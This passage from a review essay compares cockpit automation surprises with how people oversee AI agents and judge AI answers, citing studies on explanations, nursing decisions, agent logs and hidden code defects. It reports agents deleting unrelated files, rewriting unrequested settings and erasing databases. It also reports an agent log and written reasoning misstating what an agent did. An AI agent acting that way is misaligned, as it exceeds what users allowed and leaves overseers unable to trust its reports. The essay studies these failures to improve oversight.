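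Written rules did not prevent automation surprises. Pilots failed to predict what VNAV would do even though its rules existed. Observability also doesn't always require knowing the rule, since pilots can use a moving map without knowing how the FMS calculated the route. A display could similarly show a learned agent's goal, its current action and the data it is using. With a good simulation of the surroundings, designers could also run the agent forward and show its likely next actions, even if nobody can explain them. This forecast would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the operator needs it most.

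Designers can also give a system readable modes even when its components are unreadable. *The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) proposes describing any automated system by its modes, each with its own objectives, data and conditions for handing over to another. As the data change, the system calculates how well each mode suits the situation. The operator sees the result as a point moving across a geometric figure whose corners are modes, and can tell which mode is active, whether it is still suitable and which is likely to follow. This display would have been useful to the 737-300 pilots whose airspeed was falling towards the point that would trigger a mode reversion. However, the paper treats a neural network as an outside source of information that may be unreliable, so the display can show what the system does with the network's output but not why the network produced it.

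One difference from the cockpit that is harder to design around is that a learned system may change as it gathers data, or after a remote update that its operators hardly notice. A mental model that was right last month may then be wrong, whereas airline pilots can fly the same type of aircraft for years with much the same modes. The National Academies conclude that training will be less able to keep operators' knowledge up to date, so operators will depend more on the display. They also call for research on ways to tell people quickly how a system's behaviour has changed.

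For systems that operators cannot fully understand, Skraaning and colleagues suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", where operators learn a simplified rationale for what the automation does. Pilots already work this way with VNAV, and it serves them well until the aircraft does something the simplification left out. An engineer can then find the missing VNAV rule and add it to the training, but with a learned system may only be able to report that the simplification failed.

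## Can people follow what AI systems and agents are doing?

The user of a learned system has to decide whether to accept its answer, even when nobody can state the rule behind it. Many researchers expected explanations to help, because an unconvincing explanation would warn the user of a mistake. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a weakness in the evidence. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but the AI alone did better than both. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help, while the AI scored 87 per cent. Participants could have scored higher by accepting every answer, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether explanations help people judge the answers.

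Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in most conditions. The workers decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and confidence level, and others also saw an explanation.

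On every task, people working with the AI were right more often than either the AI or people working alone. Explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the display also highlighted the words behind the answer. But explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the test questions, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

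The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy to see.

The AI was primitive by today's standards, but that does not explain the result for the test questions, because one of the researchers prepared the explanations for those questions from a study guide. The researcher also wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong options, and people were reading these. Current language models can produce such arguments in any quantity.

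The researchers also tried showing people the case for each of the AI's two most likely answers whenever it was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

### Testing people on the AI's mistakes

An average can hide effects like these because a good AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, and explanations make its users 1 percentage point more accurate when it is right and 5 points less accurate when it is wrong. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.04 points (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5), even though users are worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

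Morey, Rayo and Woods found a much larger effect in a hospital task. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients on a screen showing vital signs and laboratory results. The screen sometimes also showed an AI's estimate of how likely an emergency was, notes marking the relevant data, or both. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10.

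*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100 per cent because the score reflects how well people told emergencies from other cases. If a nurse rates her concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, the gap is 4 points. A fall of 100 per cent reduces the gap to zero, and a larger fall means that she is more concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

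Adding notes to the prediction did not significantly change this, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. The display may be partly at fault, since a nurse could read the bar at a glance but had to think about the data. Notes without a prediction influenced participants in the same way, but less strongly.

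The AI had trouble with some cases that participants found easy when working alone. Participants who saw a misleading prediction often got these easy cases wrong too, even though people often justify keeping a person in charge by expecting that person to catch such mistakes. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how a hospital's staff would do. However, the researchers report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

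The reported figures describe the AI's best and worst predictions, so they do not give an overall average. Suppose an AI improves nurses' judgement by 60 per cent in four cases out of five and worsens it by 110 per cent in the fifth. The average improvement is 26 per cent (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 110). A hospital that looked only at this average would buy the system without learning that its nurses tend to worry about the wrong patient in one case out of five.

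Like Sarter and Woods, who planted difficulties in a simulated flight, Morey and colleagues test people on hard cases. In their method, Joint Activity Testing, people work through cases that the AI handles well, moderately well and badly, and the researchers report the results for each kind separately. They also need results from people working without the AI to tell whether a case was hard in itself or the AI made it hard.

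People in a test may be more suspicious than usual, as in a flight simulator, especially if the AI makes mistakes far more often than it does in normal use. A test with few mistakes is more realistic but needs many more participants.

### What the users of AI agents see

An AI agent carries out a long task by itself, for instance by editing files, running programs or filling in web forms, while its user may be doing something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and provides most of the kinds of information that agents now offer.

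| What the user sees | When | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, which the user can edit | Before the work starts | Choices that come up only later |
| Progress notes and a live view of the browser | During the work | Whatever happens while the user is away |
| A log of every action, with screenshots | During and after | Little, but it can be too long to read |
| A request for approval | Before an action the user cannot undo | Actions that do not trigger a request |
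| A final answer with a summary | At the end | Assumptions and failed searches |

People also supervise an agent before it acts and after it finishes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because agents' code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

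*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user must get the work done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. An airline crew, by contrast, can divide these two jobs between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring.

### What they miss

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave an AI agent several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because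 they happened to look at the right moment.

The log was sometimes wrong, too. One participant read in it that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, but the order contained only two.

In the second study, participants checked an agent's finished work using different kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between formats. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because an agent can take sensible steps and still copy the wrong number in one of them.

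The researchers then linked the list to the full log and compared this design with the original interface. Participants judged 77 per cent of the answers correctly with the new design and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference too small to be meaningful. They identified wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The green tick beside each completed requirement may have contributed. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's log, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met also got a tick.

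In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects, much as cockpit researchers do. Thirty-six people used an agent to write six short Python programs. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch, and the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

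| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. Most failures came from checking the wrong thing. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the billing defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

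Most of the 747-400 pilots who looked at the VNAV ALT label did not act on it, whereas participants who produced evidence of the defect recognised it 30 times out of 35. The difference is partly because someone who designs a test already suspects a particular fault. But many participants never produced the evidence, which suggests that agents' users could benefit from a display showing which requirements nobody has tested.

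Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place and gave a rating. Visible activity was also a poor guide to success. In successful tasks, participants spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes in unsuccessful tasks. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

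A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of trust growing again when nothing goes wrong, though the one-in-11 figure comes from just six people. Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had done.

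Dissanayake and colleagues found that success ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the defect, so the 39 per cent should not be taken as a general rate. They also used short exercises and an agent whose mistakes they had chosen, while real agents work on much larger programs and make other kinds of mistakes.

### Unrequested actions and mode transitions

Agents also do things nobody asked for. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give examples such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user never mentioned. They tested four commercial and open-source agents in about 7,500 runs on harmless requests. Stating in the request what the agent was allowed to do spoiled the test, because the agent could then follow the wording instead of working out the limits itself.

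*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports how often agents make such changes. The worst results included unintended changes to the body of the code in 59 per cent of coding tasks and changes to unrelated files in 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks. The usual tests of whether an agent completed its task do not reveal these changes. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 6,541 sets of changes that agents made in 268 real projects with the projects' written instructions. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never.

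These studies measure what agents do, but not how often their users notice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) comes closer by testing whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not report, along with evidence the user can check. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts it against an agent if it never tells the user about an addition. It counts it in the agent's favour if the agent tells the user afterwards and offers a way to undo the addition, but only if the action is reversible.

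*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, cites Sarter and Woods's work on mode error. The aquarium task shows the similarity. The agent switched from looking for the youth price to estimating it, much as a 737-300 reverts from vertical-speed mode to level change. Nobody commanded either change, and the work continued without interruption in both cases.

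The comparison fails in several respects. The reversion follows a fixed rule, but no such rule determines whether an agent will estimate a missing price or ask. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* also found that the same model behaved very differently depending on the software that connected it to its tools. A user who has learned how one agent behaves may therefore be wrong about another built on the same model.

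It is also harder to say when an agent has departed from the user's wishes. A pilot who selects 5,000 feet has specified the result exactly, but a user who asks about annual passes may not have thought about residency. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study changed their minds after seeing the results. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) treats this as a problem of incomplete instructions, which can lead an agent to act on the wrong target. Asking the user for confirmation could help, but users can turn off many of these requests, and developers are under pressure to make agents ask less often.

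Users of agents usually have more time than pilots. They can read the log an hour later and restore an earlier version of a file, while a crew cannot undo a crash. Users lose this advantage when an agent's action is irreversible. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that erased databases.

Software can also record an agent's actions without relying on the agent's description of them. Qu and colleagues intercepted commands on their way to the computer and also collected the events each agent reported. A display based on this kind of record could show the user that an agent had changed a file outside its assigned folder. Woods and colleagues wanted this kind of event-based feedback for pilots.

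### Can users rely on written reasoning?

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and users can often read it or a summary. A model generates this text in the same way as its other output, so nothing guarantees that it describes what actually led to the action, even when it seems to answer the pilots' question of why the automation is doing something. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that generated explanations may not be faithful to the underlying process, and Dhanorkar and colleagues include mismatches between reasoning and action among the known flaws of AI-written code.

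Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful without understanding the model's internal workings. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected the result. Models have done this often enough in published tests that users should not treat written reasoning as a complete record.

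The written reasoning can still be useful because it may reveal a misunderstanding or an unwanted plan before the agent acts. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out intermediate steps, at least some of those steps must contribute to the answer. But a user cannot tell from the text alone which parts matter or what is missing.

The labels on a flight mode annunciator (FMA) normally show the correct mode because they come from the system that sets it, but pilots often misunderstand them. Written reasoning has almost the opposite weakness, because it can be fluent but false. The law school questions suggest that a false account of this kind may be more persuasive than no account. Users therefore need to compare the reasoning with what the agent did and with the result.

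### What regulators require

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the requirements of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to the risk and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on it too much, and intervene or stop it.

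The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 does not specify a test of operators' understanding. Morey, Rayo and Woods object in AI Frontiers that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's judgement. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly criticise such rules for assuming that oversight is feasible without specifying how it would work. A developer could provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about over-reliance without measuring how often operators notice that the system is wrong.

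In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to give users clear and relevant explanations, with detail and timing that suit the situation. General certification rules in Europe and the United States also require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where this matters to the crew's work. Manufacturers normally evaluate new designs with pilots, but neither the guidance nor the rules set a standard test of understanding with a pass mark.

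Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, warns that working with AI may give crews even less insight into their automation, and cites doubts that existing human-factors methods will be adequate. A test for such systems would have to include cases where the AI is wrong and set a limit on how many of these errors operators may miss. The limit would depend on how much harm a missed error could cause and how well the same operators perform without the AI.
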